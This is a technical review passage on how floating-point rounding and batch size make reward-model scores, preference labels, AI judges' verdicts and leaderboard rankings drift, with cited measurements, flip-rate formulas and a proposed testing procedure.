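### Smaller drift and wider margins

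Shrinking q also reduces the number of close calls. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast to do this. It stores a model's weights in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before they are needed, and does all the computation in FP32. This uses 34 per cent less memory than storing everything in FP32, but the computation is still slow. In tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of maths problems, fewer than 3.4 per cent of the answers diverged when the batch size or the GPUs changed, compared with over 90 per cent with ordinary BF16. Rounding a reward model's weights to BF16 for storage may change its scores, but by the same amount in every batch, so it causes no drift.

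Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty left the arithmetic alone and tried to widen the margins by fine-tuning. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − margin)

The margin here is the gap between the model's own top two tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Steps with a margin above m incur no penalty, and m is 2q, the threshold from the rule. An earlier version widened the gap between the correct token and its nearest rival, but when the correct token ranked third or seventh, the penalty pushed it up towards the top token and created new near-ties.

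They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced flips by 35 per cent, from 197 to 128, and the share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. Accuracy fell from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent. With smaller values of m, accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.4 points, differences that could be due to chance. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

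The worst case did not improve. The remaining flips occurred at the same margins as before, with a median of 0.125, because the penalty makes small margins less common but does not rule them out, and training cannot change how the GPU rounds. A system like MarginGate would still need about the same threshold. In one fine-tuned version, a single flip at a margin of 0.875 would have raised the share of steps to check from 8 to 10 per cent.

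The method suits a reward model even less. Widening the margin in a language model makes its top choice of next word more likely, but a reward model's margin predicts which response people will prefer. If people like two responses about equally, widening the margin from 0.05 to 1.5 would raise the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scored one from 51 per cent to 82 per cent.

### When the measured q is too small

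The 2q rule is guaranteed to hold only if no score ever moves by more than q. If q is set at the 99.9th percentile, one score in a thousand moves further than that, or about 200 of the 200,000 scores in 100,000 preference pairs. Most of these would do no harm, because a decision can flip only if its margin is also not far above the threshold. In a text of 1,000 tokens, however, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one step exceeds the 99.9th percentile, if the steps are independent.

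*Cadence* (2026) gives an example from outside language models, a program that uses a model's predictions to compress records of electricity demand. Drift has about an 8 in a million chance of flipping any one value. That chance is negligible for a single value, but at least one flip is nearly certain in a million values, and one flip ruins every value after it. A judge's written reasoning has the same weakness. A percentile is a more reasonable choice for preference labels, because a flipped label leaves the others intact.

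Basing the threshold on the largest measured drift is safer but doesn't guarantee that it will catch every flip. Chu and colleagues measured a maximum drift of 0.91 on Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a threshold of 1.81 before rounding. In the full test, a threshold of 2.0 still missed some flips, and the next one they tried, 4.0, caught them all. A flip at a margin above 2.0 requires at least one score to move by 1.0 or more, so the calibration had missed the largest movements. For the reasoning model, the calculated threshold was 7.75, but 8.0 still missed some flips and 16.0 caught them all. They therefore use the rule only to choose a range of thresholds, then select the smallest one that reproduces every text in a calibration set.

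Adding up the worst rounding error that each operation could make gives a guaranteed q. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares such limits with measured percentiles for the individual operations in several neural networks. For transformers, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. If the same ratio held for a whole reward model with a measured q of 0.0016, the guaranteed tie band would be between 0.32 and 3.2 wide on each side. At the upper end, it would include pairs where the model gives one response a 96 per cent chance of being the one people prefer.

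A change of kernel can also make an old q useless. When Wu and Xu switched to a basic version of attention that rounds its intermediate results to BF16, the largest error in a question's token scores averaged about 2, compared with about 0.26 for the better BF16 kernels. Even among questions with a margin of 1 or more, the top token changed in 2.7 per cent.

### Four disputed questions

The disagreement between the three views comes down to four questions that measurements can help to answer.

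One open question is how large drift is compared with the margins between scores. If few pairs of responses have scores within 2q of each other, protecting those pairs takes little work, and developers who treat drift as noise can ignore them with little harm. Late in training, however, a policy may write several nearly identical responses to the same prompt. Many pairs could then have scores that close, and selective checking would mean checking almost every pair. Answering the question requires measuring margins and drift on the same reward model, using the responses it actually scores.

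Averaging works only if errors in different batches tend to cancel. The 2q rule doesn't require this, because it assumes that both scores move in the worst direction. Reproducible arithmetic doesn't require it either, though it can preserve a consistent bias.

The view that only close decisions need protection is harder to defend in training, where errors may compound. A margin check protects a choice, but reinforcement learning also uses the scores and probabilities themselves. In GRPO, a changed reward score changes the advantages even if the responses keep their order, and the updated policy then generates the next set of responses. Xin and colleagues report a GRPO run that collapsed with standard kernels but stayed stable when the sampler and trainer computed identical probabilities. The differences between sampler and trainer affected tokens at every margin, so checking only the close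 calls would have left most of them in place. The run doesn't show that drift in reward scores does similar damage, because it only removed differences in token probabilities.

Selective checking makes sense only if it slows servers less than making everything reproducible. When *LLM-42* appeared in January 2026, the deterministic modes slowed servers considerably. By November, Xin and colleagues could make every request to Llama-3.1-8B batch-invariant while adding only 3.5 to 5.1 per cent to the median response time. Their version of LLM-42 added more than that when it protected just 2 per cent of requests. Zhao and colleagues also report that their method has higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels when every request has to be deterministic.

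## How far reward scores drift, and whether preference labels flip

How many preference labels flip depends on how far a reward model's scores drift and how many pairs of responses have nearly equal scores. Researchers have measured this drift directly in only a few reward models, most of them small or old. For larger models, the best available evidence is drift in the token scores of ordinary language models, which is only a rough guide.

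### Measurements on reward models

In the cleanest test, Pulipaka and colleagues found that reward scores drifted by at most 0.0016 between batch sizes of one and eight. They mainly used OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large reward model and checked some results on an Electra-based one. Both have fewer than a billion parameters. The responses came from hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and the models ran in FP32 on a laptop GPU.

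Switching software and hardware changed the scores more than batching did. The researchers rebuilt the reward model to run in ONNX Runtime, a program for fast inference, and compared its scores with the PyTorch original's. On a CPU the scores differed by at most 0.000006. On a GPU they differed by 0.0019 on average and by up to 0.0042.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI experiment that trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model was trained with padding after the text, but during reinforcement learning the padding came before the prompt. Scores under the two layouts differed by −0.00054 on average, which is tiny compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 1.9. But this is a signed average, so changes of +0.05 and −0.05 would cancel out. It shows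 that neither layout gave noticeably higher scores overall, but not how far individual scores moved.

Developers now mostly use larger reward models in BF16. *CTTS* (2025), a study of how to combine several models' answers, ran eight reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all in BF16. No published study appears to have measured how far a current reward model of this size changes its scores for the same responses when the batch size changes. Researchers often assume that the scores don't vary. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) evaluates its reward models with ten seeds each because they use random sampling, but runs ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model included for comparison, only once because it is deterministic. Repeating that run under identical conditions would presumably give the same result, but changing the batch size might change it.

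Users sometimes report changed scores on the forums where developers publish their models, but these reports are mostly about larger faults. In *batched predictions with padding through the model don't seem to work correctly*, karthikramen found that ArmoRM scored a response differently in a batch, and traced the problem to compressing the model to 8-bit integers after first suspecting the padding. In *unexpected results*, ShikaiChen ran a 27-billion-parameter reward model in BF16 and got −4.5 and −6.03 for two example responses, instead of the published 0.56 and −8.5. The margin shrank from about 9 to 1.5, and the user had verified that the model files were intact. In *Reward model returns 0 scores for all cases*, iseesaw got a score of zero for every response on four GPUs, which the model's developers could not reproduce. Reordered additions would not normally cause changes this large,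 so a developer who sees one should look for a fault before trying to measure drift.

Some related models give a better idea of what BF16 does to close comparisons. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested two models that read a research paper and predict whether reviewers will accept it. Like a reward model, each turns a text into one number. The study scored papers before and after edits to a paragraph, on two types of Nvidia GPU. In BF16, the original papers' scores had correlations above 0.998 between the GPUs. The score changes caused by the edits were much smaller, and their correlations between the GPUs were only 0.68 for one model and 0.66 for the other.

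In FP32 the two GPUs agreed on the effects of the edits too, with correlations above 0.999. But the effects measured in BF16 correlated at only 0.38 and 0.46 with those measured in FP32. The two GPUs' BF16 results agreed with each other better than either agreed with the FP32 results, so part of the BF16 error must have been the same on both GPUs, and averaging over GPUs would not remove it. A reward model may behave the same way, ranking varied responses reliably while rounding error hides the difference between two nearly identical ones.

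### Token scores as a guide to scale

Token scores come from the same kinds of layers as reward scores, and researchers have measured drift in token scores much more thoroughly. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty increased Qwen2.5-0.5B's batch size from 1 to 32, the change in the gap between the top two tokens' scores had a standard deviation of 0.084 in BF16, 0.011 in FP16 and 0.00001 in FP32. Of 32,640 top tokens, 320 changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

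In both 16-bit formats, the standard deviation was about 1.3 times the spacing between neighbouring numbers, and one change in a thousand exceeded six times the spacing. These ratios help translate the results to reward models, whose scores are usually smaller and therefore more finely spaced. For a reward score between 4 and 8, 1.3 times the BF16 spacing is about 0.04. This is only an estimate, because errors from earlier layers may not shrink with the final score.

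The changes were larger in the long-context test of Qwen3-4B by Eltahir and colleagues, where one in ten exceeded 0.63. Each of their scores combines several token scores from different passages, so it contains more than one rounding error. Wu and Xu recorded, for each question, the largest change among all 152,064 token scores of Qwen2.5-7B. This largest change averaged 0.28 when the batch size went from one to 50 in BF16, about the same as the 0.26 average when switching from FP32 to BF16.

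| Study | Model | Format | What changed | Size of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Reward model | FP32 | Batch size, 1 to 8 | At most 0.0016 |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward model | BF16 and FP32 mixed | Side of the padding | −0.00054 on average, signed |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Language model | BF16 | Batch size, 1 to 32 | Standard deviation 0.084 |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Language model | FP16 | Batch size, 1 to 32 | Standard deviation 0.011 |
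| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Language model | FP32 | Batch size, 1 to 32 | Standard deviation 0.00001 |
| Eltahir and colleagues | Language model | BF16 | Batch size, 1 to 8 | Median 0.25, largest 1.75 |
| Wu and Xu | Language model | BF16 | Batch size, 1 to 50 | 0.28, average of the largest change per question |

A single test can also show no drift by accident, as happened to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty at certain text lengths. Their early BF16 runs on an older GPU, Nvidia's T4, also showed no effect of batching, because the T4 has no BF16 hardware and the software it falls back on is batch-invariant.

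### From drift to a flip rate

Suppose a change of batch lowers the chosen response's lead by 0.04 in every pair. The labels that flip are those of pairs whose lead was between 0 and 0.04. If about 9 per cent of pairs fall within each unit of margin near zero, then 0.04 × 9 per cent, or 0.36 per cent, of the labels flip. Raising every lead by 0.04 would flip about as many labels in the other direction. Averaging over drifts of different sizes gives

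share of labels that flip ≈ f(0) × mean |δ|

δ is the drift in a pair's margin, and f(0) is the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of pairs per unit of margin. The formula assumes that margins near zero are spread evenly over the range of the drift and that the size of the drift doesn't depend on the margin.

The FP16 token scores provide a check on the formula. The gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05 at 4.3 per cent of steps, which implies a density of about 0.86. Because this gap can't be negative, only drift that narrows it can cause a flip, which halves the rate. With a typical drift of 0.0106, the formula predicts a flip rate of 0.46 per cent, compared with the observed 0.19 per cent. The prediction should be somewhat too high because it uses the standard deviation of the drift, which is larger than the mean absolute drift.

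Benchmarks usually publish accuracy, which shows only the net effect. If 20 labels change from right to wrong and 31 from wrong to right, 51 labels have flipped, but the number of correct ones has risen by only 11. The net change depends on the signed average of the drift:

net change in accuracy ≈ f(0) × mean δ

with δ positive when drift favours the chosen response. Drift that goes equally often in both directions has an expected net change of zero, however many labels it flips.

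### The RewardBench case

RewardBench is a widely used test of whether a reward model scores the response people preferred above the one they rejected. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the benchmark's maintainers describe the best-known case of batch size changing a reward model's results. The article is undated but must be from 2024 or later, since the benchmark first appeared in 2024.

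A user tested a 7-billion-parameter model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Its accuracy was 0.429 at a batch size of one, 0.476 at two and 0.480 at three. The jump of almost five points between batch sizes of one and two is a sign of a fault. An accuracy below one half is not in itself a sign of one, because the model rates how harmful a response is.

The maintainers found several faults in the surrounding software. When they put five copies of the same text into one batch, a model based on DeBERTa returned five different scores, from −1.98 to −2.74, a range of nearly 400 FP16 steps. Another model correctly gave all five copies the same score. The article attributes the differences to the batching code for DeBERTa in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would have the same effect if it had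 been left on. With a third model, the software cut off the end marker of long texts, where the model should read its score.

The maintainers then stopped truncating texts, moved the padding to the left and ran more tests. The table shows how many of 985 pairs each of three models ranked correctly.

| Model | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 | Mean margin at batch size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
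| A stronger reward model | 753 | 759 | 764 | 2.64 |
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | 581 | 590 | 591 | 0.82 |
| beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, correct chat template | 445 | 449 | 454 | −0.16 |

The stronger model's accuracy rose from 0.764 to 0.776, or by 1.1 points. To find out whether rounding could do this, one needs the density of its margins at zero. The article gives their mean, 2.64, but not their standard deviation. Assuming that it was 3.3 and that the margins followed a normal distribution,

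f(0) = e^(−2.64² / (2 × 3.3²)) / (3.3 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.088

The assumption is reasonable because it implies an accuracy of 0.79, close to the observed figure. If all the flips went in the same direction, a gain of 1.1 points would need a mean drift of 0.011 / 0.088, or about 0.13. A standard deviation of 4.4 would raise the required drift only to about 0.15.

The scores printed in the article are in FP16, where adjacent values between 4 and 8 are 0.0039 apart. A drift of 0.13 is more than 30 of these steps, while FP16 token scores typically drifted by 1.3 steps. At 1.3 steps, the formula predicts fewer than one flip among the 985 labels.

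The other figures also suggest that something besides rounding affected the scores. Between batch sizes 1 and 20, the stronger model's mean margin fell by 0.013, whereas a general shift in favour of the chosen responses would have raised it. Random drift in both directions could produce a net gain by chance, but a gain of 11 pairs would be more than two standard deviations from zero unless at least 30 labels flipped, which would take a mean drift of about 0.35. The maintainers also found that avoiding FP16 helped but did not solve the problem. If the order of addition had been the only cause, FP32 should have reduced the drift by a factor of thousands.

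Exact ties might explain part of the pattern. In four of the article's five series, accuracy was lowest at a batch size of one. Suppose some pairs contain two identical texts, either because the dataset includes duplicates or because the software cuts both texts off before they differ. At a batch size of one, both texts get exactly the same score. If the program counts ties as wrong answers, all these pairs lower the accuracy. In larger batches, the two texts may have different amounts of padding, which changes their scores slightly and breaks the ties, so about half of the pairs become correct by chance. Just 22 such pairs would be enough to give the stronger model 11 more correct answers, and its mean margin would hardly change.

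The results from before the fixes fit this explanation. Between batch sizes 1 and 5, the beaver model rose from 425 correct pairs to 470, while its mean margin changed by less than 0.001. The same model's results with the wrong chat template do not fit it: correct pairs rose from 459 at batch size 1 to 472 at 3, then fell to 458 at 20. The explanation is therefore a guess, but counting the exact ties at batch size 1 would test it.

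Interconnects concludes that an error of 1 to 3 per cent is unavoidable in most results of this kind. That may have been true of the software at the time, but rounding alone should cause much less. Assuming the same density of margins and a BF16 drift of 0.04, about 0.4 per cent of labels would flip, or 3 or 4 of the 985, and their effects on accuracy would partly cancel out. With the FP32 drift that Pulipaka and colleagues measured, fewer than 3 labels in 10,000 would flip.

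The effect of one flip on a published score depends on the benchmark. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, a model usually has to score one good response above three bad ones. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subjects, which count equally toward the total score. One flip changes the total by 0.10 points in the subject on following precise instructions, which has 160 prompts, and by 0.03 points in the largest subject, which has 495. The best model in the paper led by 2.0 points, far more than a few flips could overturn, but some lower-ranked models were only 0.1 points apart.

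### Choosing the best of many responses

Developers also use reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Drift can change which response is selected, but the possible loss of reward is small.

Let r(y) be the score of response y in a reference computation, and let r′(y) be its score in the batch that the developer actually runs. Suppose the two never differ by more than e. If y* has the highest reference score and ŷ has the highest score in the actual batch, then

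r(ŷ) ≥ r′(ŷ) − e ≥ r′(y*) − e ≥ r(y*) − 2e

The first and last steps each allow for an error of e, and the middle step holds because ŷ scored highest in the actual batch. The chosen response is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one, regardless of n. If scores can drift by up to one BF16 step of 0.03125, the chosen response is at most 0.0625 worse than the best. The argument is closely related to the 2q rule for margins, but it doesn't require any pair to have a clear winner.

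*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026), a study of ways to stop language models from reproducing protected text, selected the best of 64 responses using a reward computed in BF16. It then rescored 32,000 responses at another batch size, on another type of GPU and in FP32. Depending on the change, a different response won for 5.6 to 8.6 per cent of prompts. Choosing the new winner lowered the reward by only 0.011 to 0.03 nats, less than 1 per cent of the 5.1-nat gap that the paper compares it with. Nats measure log-probabilities, so the reward may come from a language model's token probabilities rather than a trained reward model.

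The choice changed much more often than the 0.4 per cent estimated for preference labels, partly because the best of many responses tend to have similar scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, but the top two of 64 differ by only about 0.4. Sampling more responses therefore makes the choice less stable, but doesn't change the limit on the loss. Developers can ignore the drift if they only want a good response, but not if they need to show later why the system chose a particular one.

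The limit applies only to the reward model's scores. People might like the new winner much less than the old one, but the model scored the two nearly the same, so even perfect arithmetic would not have helped distinguish them.

### What rare flips do to training data

Drift can put wrong labels into training data when a reward model or an AI judge chooses the preferred response. Rounding and batching don't affect labels that people choose.

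To see how much harm a few flips can do, suppose that people prefer response A with probability p, and that an error reverses each label with probability ε. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly would learn

p′ = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Label errors pull every prediction towards 50 per cent. With an error rate of 0.4 per cent, a true probability of 75 per cent becomes 74.8 per cent, and the learned margin falls from 1.10 to 1.09. This calculation spreads the errors evenly over all pairs, which overstates the damage from drift, because drift flips the labels of nearly tied pairs. Even if drift made the label of a pair with a margin of 0.06 completely random, the predicted probability would change by only 1.5 percentage points.

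Labels for close pairs are unreliable anyway. In the data Huang and colleagues used, labellers rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model agreed with about 80 per cent of the labels rated 1 and 77 per cent of those rated 9, but with only 58 or 59 per cent of those rated 4 or 6. Huang and colleagues take 1 to mean very low confidence and find the high agreement puzzling. It would make sense if the ends of the scale meant a clear preference for one response or the other and the middle meant a near-tie. Overall the model agreed with 69 per cent of the validation labels, so a few flips per thousand labels add very little to the existing disagreement.

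Training methods that account for the strength of a preference reduce the effect further. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several. One replaces the label "A is better" with a probability, for example 0.95 when A is significantly better and 0.65 when it is negligibly better. In the usual training loss, the push on the margin equals the label minus the predicted probability. Reversing an ordinary label from 1 to 0 therefore changes the push by 1, while reversing a label from 0.65 to 0.35 changes it by only 0.3. Another method multiplies the loss by a weight, such as 3 for strong preferences and 1 for weak ones. Afsharrad and colleagues criticise both methods because developers must choose the numbers by hand. Their own method learns from the data where one level of preference ends and the next begins.

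All this assumes that the flips are unrelated to the content of the responses, but they might depend on length. Software that groups responses of similar length processes long and short ones in batches of different shapes. If one shape gave slightly higher scores than another, the flips would tend to favour longer or shorter responses, and a reward model trained on the labels could learn that preference. None of these studies shows that this happens, but the shared BF16 error in the paper-acceptance models is a reason to check.

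Flips are more common in some other kinds of evaluation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of language models in conversation, found that about one verdict in ten changed between FP32 and either 16-bit format. The low estimates here apply to a model that scores a finished response in a single pass.

### How to measure drift in a reward model

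Testing a current reward model would not need much equipment. In May 2024 vwxyzjn, whose GitHub account also hosts the code of Huang and colleagues, published a short script that runs part of such a test. It scores four responses with the padding on the right, scores them again with the prompts padded on the left, then scores two of them in a smaller batch. The script computes each token's position from the real text, so padding can't shift it, and reads the score at the last real token. It doesn't repeat any of the runs, and four responses are too few to estimate a flip rate. A fuller test would follow the procedure for measuring q, in which a developer scores every response alone, repeats that run as a control and then scores the responses in batches. It would add the following.

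1. Collect at least 1,000 pairs of responses like those the model will score in practice, including some nearly identical pairs.
2. Do the control run in a new process, and run each batch twice as well. If any score changes, find the cause before going on.
3. Put several copies of one response into the same batch. A large difference between their scores means that the software has a fault.
4. Use several batch sizes, and short, medium and long responses.
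5. Besides the tokens and positions, check that the model reads its score at the same token in every run.
6. Repeat part of the test in FP32 with TensorFloat-32 switched off. If the drift does not become far smaller, rounding is probably not the main cause.
7. For each pair, record the change in both scores and in the margin. Count the flips in each direction, and count exact ties separately.

The report on the test should include the mean signed drift, the mean absolute drift, the 99.9th percentile and the largest change. It should give the mean signed drift separately for long and short responses, to show whether the drift favours either. Readers will also need the batch sizes, text lengths, number format, GPU type and software versions to compare the results.

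Counting flips is an inefficient way to estimate a low flip rate. If the true rate is 0.4 per cent, 1,000 pairs will contain about four flips, and chance alone could make it two or six. Finding none would only rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The formula f(0) × mean |δ| makes better use of the same data, because every response contributes to the estimate of the drift. With margins like those of the stronger model in the RewardBench case, nearly 90 of the 1,000 pairs would have a margin between −0.5 and 0.5, enough to estimate f(0), the density of margins at zero, to within about 11 per cent. If a developer observes many more flips than the formula predicts, as in the RewardBench case, the likely explanation is a software fault.

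## Whether judges' verdicts and model rankings change

Rounding should flip only a few preference labels in a thousand when a reward model scores finished responses in a single pass. AI judges and the models they rank are more susceptible because they generate text. Rounding can therefore change a leaderboard by altering the judge's verdicts, the ranked models' responses, or both.

### How one changed token reaches the verdict

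A judge that writes out its reasons chooses hundreds of words before its verdict, instead of only choosing "A" or "B". Suppose it has written "Response A is more", and "thorough" and "concise" are nearly tied as the next word. In one batch it picks "thorough" and praises A's coverage, and in another it picks "concise" and compares lengths. The verdict then follows a different argument, so it can change even if the scores for "A" and "B" were far apart in the first run. A tie band around the verdict token would not catch this, because it only checks whether those two scores are close.

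If every token has the same chance p of flipping, independently of the others, then for texts of T tokens

share of texts that differ somewhere = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If p is 0.5 per cent, 63 per cent of 200-token texts differ. The share would be 47 per cent at the lowest rate that Chu and colleagues measured (0.32 per cent) and 92 per cent at the highest (1.27 per cent). Their models were solving problems, not judging, so these figures are only a guide to what a judge would do.

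In practice, flips cluster in texts with many near-ties, so fewer texts differ than the formula predicts, but the share is still large. Yuan and colleagues had models answer 500 maths problems in 12 set-ups with different batch sizes, GPU types and numbers of GPUs. In BF16, 78 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 90 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's differed somewhere among the 12 runs. The first difference came after 38 tokens on average for Llama and 104 for Qwen. In FP32, only 9 per cent of Llama's answers and 2 per cent of Qwen's differed.

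Most of these differences probably don't matter. In the four ordinary chat models that Chu and colleagues tested, the token from the other batch was one of the top two candidates in 94 to 99 per cent of flips, and always in the top three. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "that" replacing "the", which may not change the final answer. When Xin and colleagues varied the server load, only about 1 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's final answers changed, although far more solutions must have differed in wording if tokens flipped at anything like these rates.

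For a judge,

share of verdicts that change = share of texts that differ × share of those that reach another verdict

If 63 per cent of the texts differ and 5 per cent of those end in another verdict, about 3 per cent of verdicts change. Suppose a judge that answers at once flips its verdict 0.5 per cent of the time, as often as an average token changes. Writing out reasons then makes the judge less stable if more than 0.8 per cent of the changed texts reach another verdict. That threshold is low, but reasoning could also make the judge more certain and so widen the margin at the final step.

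There is a good argument for letting an AI judge reason step by step, even if this changes a few verdicts in a hundred, because it can make the judge more accurate. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI marking of physics work with human marking. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked short questions without a model solution, its average error was 18.5 per cent of the available marks if it gave a mark straight away, and 10.8 per cent if it was told to reason step by step first.

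### Repeated verdicts at temperature 0

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often AI judges' verdicts changed when they judged the same pair of responses again. Each of the 29 questions had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two OpenAI models judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0.

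At temperature 1, 13.3 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the same question. At temperature 0, the figures fell to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini's remaining disagreement came from 7 of the 29 questions, where about one verdict in three was in the minority.

These percentages understate how often two runs disagree. If only two verdicts are possible and a share f of the verdicts on a question is in the minority, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). Applying this formula to GPT-4o-mini's results for each question at temperature 1 gives disagreement on about 18 per cent of questions, or more if some of the minority verdicts were ties.

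Yeadon and colleagues also repeated their marking at temperature 0. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions five times. Between 89 and 93 per cent of the answers got the same mark every time, depending on whether DeepSeek was also given a model solution. Most of the others varied by one mark.

Essay marks were far less stable. The researchers had the model mark 60 scripts of five short essays each, six times, and no script got the same total in all six runs. A script's total varied with a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some totals moved by as much as 15. Comparing these totals with marks for the short questions exaggerates the difference, because a script's total can change if the mark for any of its five essays does. Even so, only about 10 per cent of individual essays got the same mark in every run.

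The model returned only a number for both kinds of work, so written reasoning can't explain the difference. The marking scale probably explains part of it. Most of the short questions were worth one or two marks, so the model had two or three possible answers, and one was often much more likely than the rest. Each essay had 21 possible marks, and when two of them, such as 12 and 13, are almost equally likely, the near-tie falls on the token that sets the mark. The essays were also hard to judge. The human markers hardly agreed with one another, and the model's rankings correlated at about 0.85 from run to run but at only about 0.1 with the human ranking.

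Neither study can show that rounding caused the changes. Customers of a hosted model can't hold the batch constant or switch to batch-invariant kernels, so they can't separate the effects of rounding from those of a change in hardware, software or model. Yagubyan considers rounding and batching in the service the likely cause. Yeadon and colleagues name batching and expert routing as possible causes.

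Something other than rounding may also have affected both sets of results. In Yagubyan's main trials the order of the two responses was random, and the paper doesn't mention fixing it at temperature 0. A judge that always chose the first response would then contradict itself in about half of the trials, even with perfect arithmetic. One question had that rate. In the physics study, 91 to 97 per cent of the short answers got identical marks across five runs at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8, slightly more than at temperature 0. Rounding alone shouldn't produce this pattern, because random sampling should make near-tied marks less repeatable.

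Xie and Alanwar's controlled experiment is better evidence of how batching affects a judge. In it, GPU batching alone changed at most about 2 per cent of decisions. Yagubyan's close pairs might well be more sensitive, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 7.9 per cent to rounding error.

### A controlled test of refusals

The clearest evidence about cause comes from a test of the models that a judge might assess. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether batching can change a chatbot's decision to refuse a harmful request. The test ran each prompt at batch sizes from 1 to 32, always at temperature 0, and compared the answers. The prompts included harmful requests, other safety prompts, and ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. If batching affected refusals in particular, answers to the safety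 prompts should change more often than answers to the ordinary questions.

The first study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 31,410 scored answers. An automatic scorer's labels changed on 0.51 per cent of the safety prompts and 0.14 per cent of the ordinary questions. A reviewer read 63 of the answers that seemed to have changed and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. In most of the other 46, the model had refused both times in different words, and the scorer had misread one of the refusals. Correcting for this gives a flip rate of about 0.16 per cent. This estimate depends on one person's reading of 63 answers, so it could easily be off by half.

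A larger study of 15 models found that labels changed about equally often on safety prompts and other prompts, so it did not confirm that safety prompts are more sensitive. The rate varied from zero to 2.39 per cent between models, but these figures come from the automatic scorer and probably include many refusals that it misread. Labels changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times. The type of safety training a model had received didn't predict its rate. The best predictor was how often batching changed the model's output at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Developers can measure this easily because they don't have to judge whether any answer is harmful.

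Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters, and found no overall effect. But the test could only have detected a difference of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate, and Kadadekar could confirm from the server logs that the requests had shared a batch in only 22 per cent of cases. The result therefore adds only a little support to Kasa and colleagues' finding that the other texts in a batch normally don't matter.

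The last experiment reran, on an H100 GPU, 55 cases from the first study whose score had changed. With vLLM's standard kernels, the text changed in 25 cases and the label in 22. With the batch-invariant kernels, no text or label changed. The prompts, models and GPU were the same in both runs, so the standard kernels must have caused the 22 label changes. The automatic scorer's mistakes can't have affected the batch-invariant result, because there was no changed text for it to score wrongly.

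Kadadekar chose the 55 cases because they had changed before, so the 22 flips among them don't show how often labels flip in practice. The other 33 kept their labels on the new machine, so a flip found on one GPU may not recur on another. The experiment also covered only small models in FP16. Still, it tested refusals in a way that isn't possible with a hosted judge.

### When two models swap places

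A ranking depends on the difference between two models' scores. If models A and B answer the same n questions and get scores of a_i and b_i on question i,

lead = average of (a_i − b_i)

A second run with other batches changes each difference by some amount e_i. The models swap places if the average of these changes goes against A and is larger than the lead. If the changes are independent and centred on zero,

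chance of a swap ≈ Φ(−lead × √n / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ² is the variance of the change in the paired difference:

σ² = Var(change in a) + Var(change in b) − 2 × Cov(change in a, change in b)

The last term covers changes that affect both models alike. If a judge becomes slightly stricter with both models, both scores fall and the lead stays the same. Differences in question difficulty don't enter the formula, because both runs use the same questions. They matter only for whether the lead would hold on new questions.

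For questions scored as right or wrong, σ² is about c_A + c_B, where c is the share of a model's answers that change between right and wrong from one run to the next. The table gives the standard deviation of the change in the lead, in percentage points, when c is the same for both models.

| Answers that change, per model | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
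| 2% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

On 1,000 questions with 2 per cent of answers changing independently, a lead of half a point would reverse in about one rerun in five, and a lead of 2 points in fewer than one in a thousand. Even if the changes are not independent, when A leads by 20 questions, B cannot draw level unless at least 20 answers change in B's favour.

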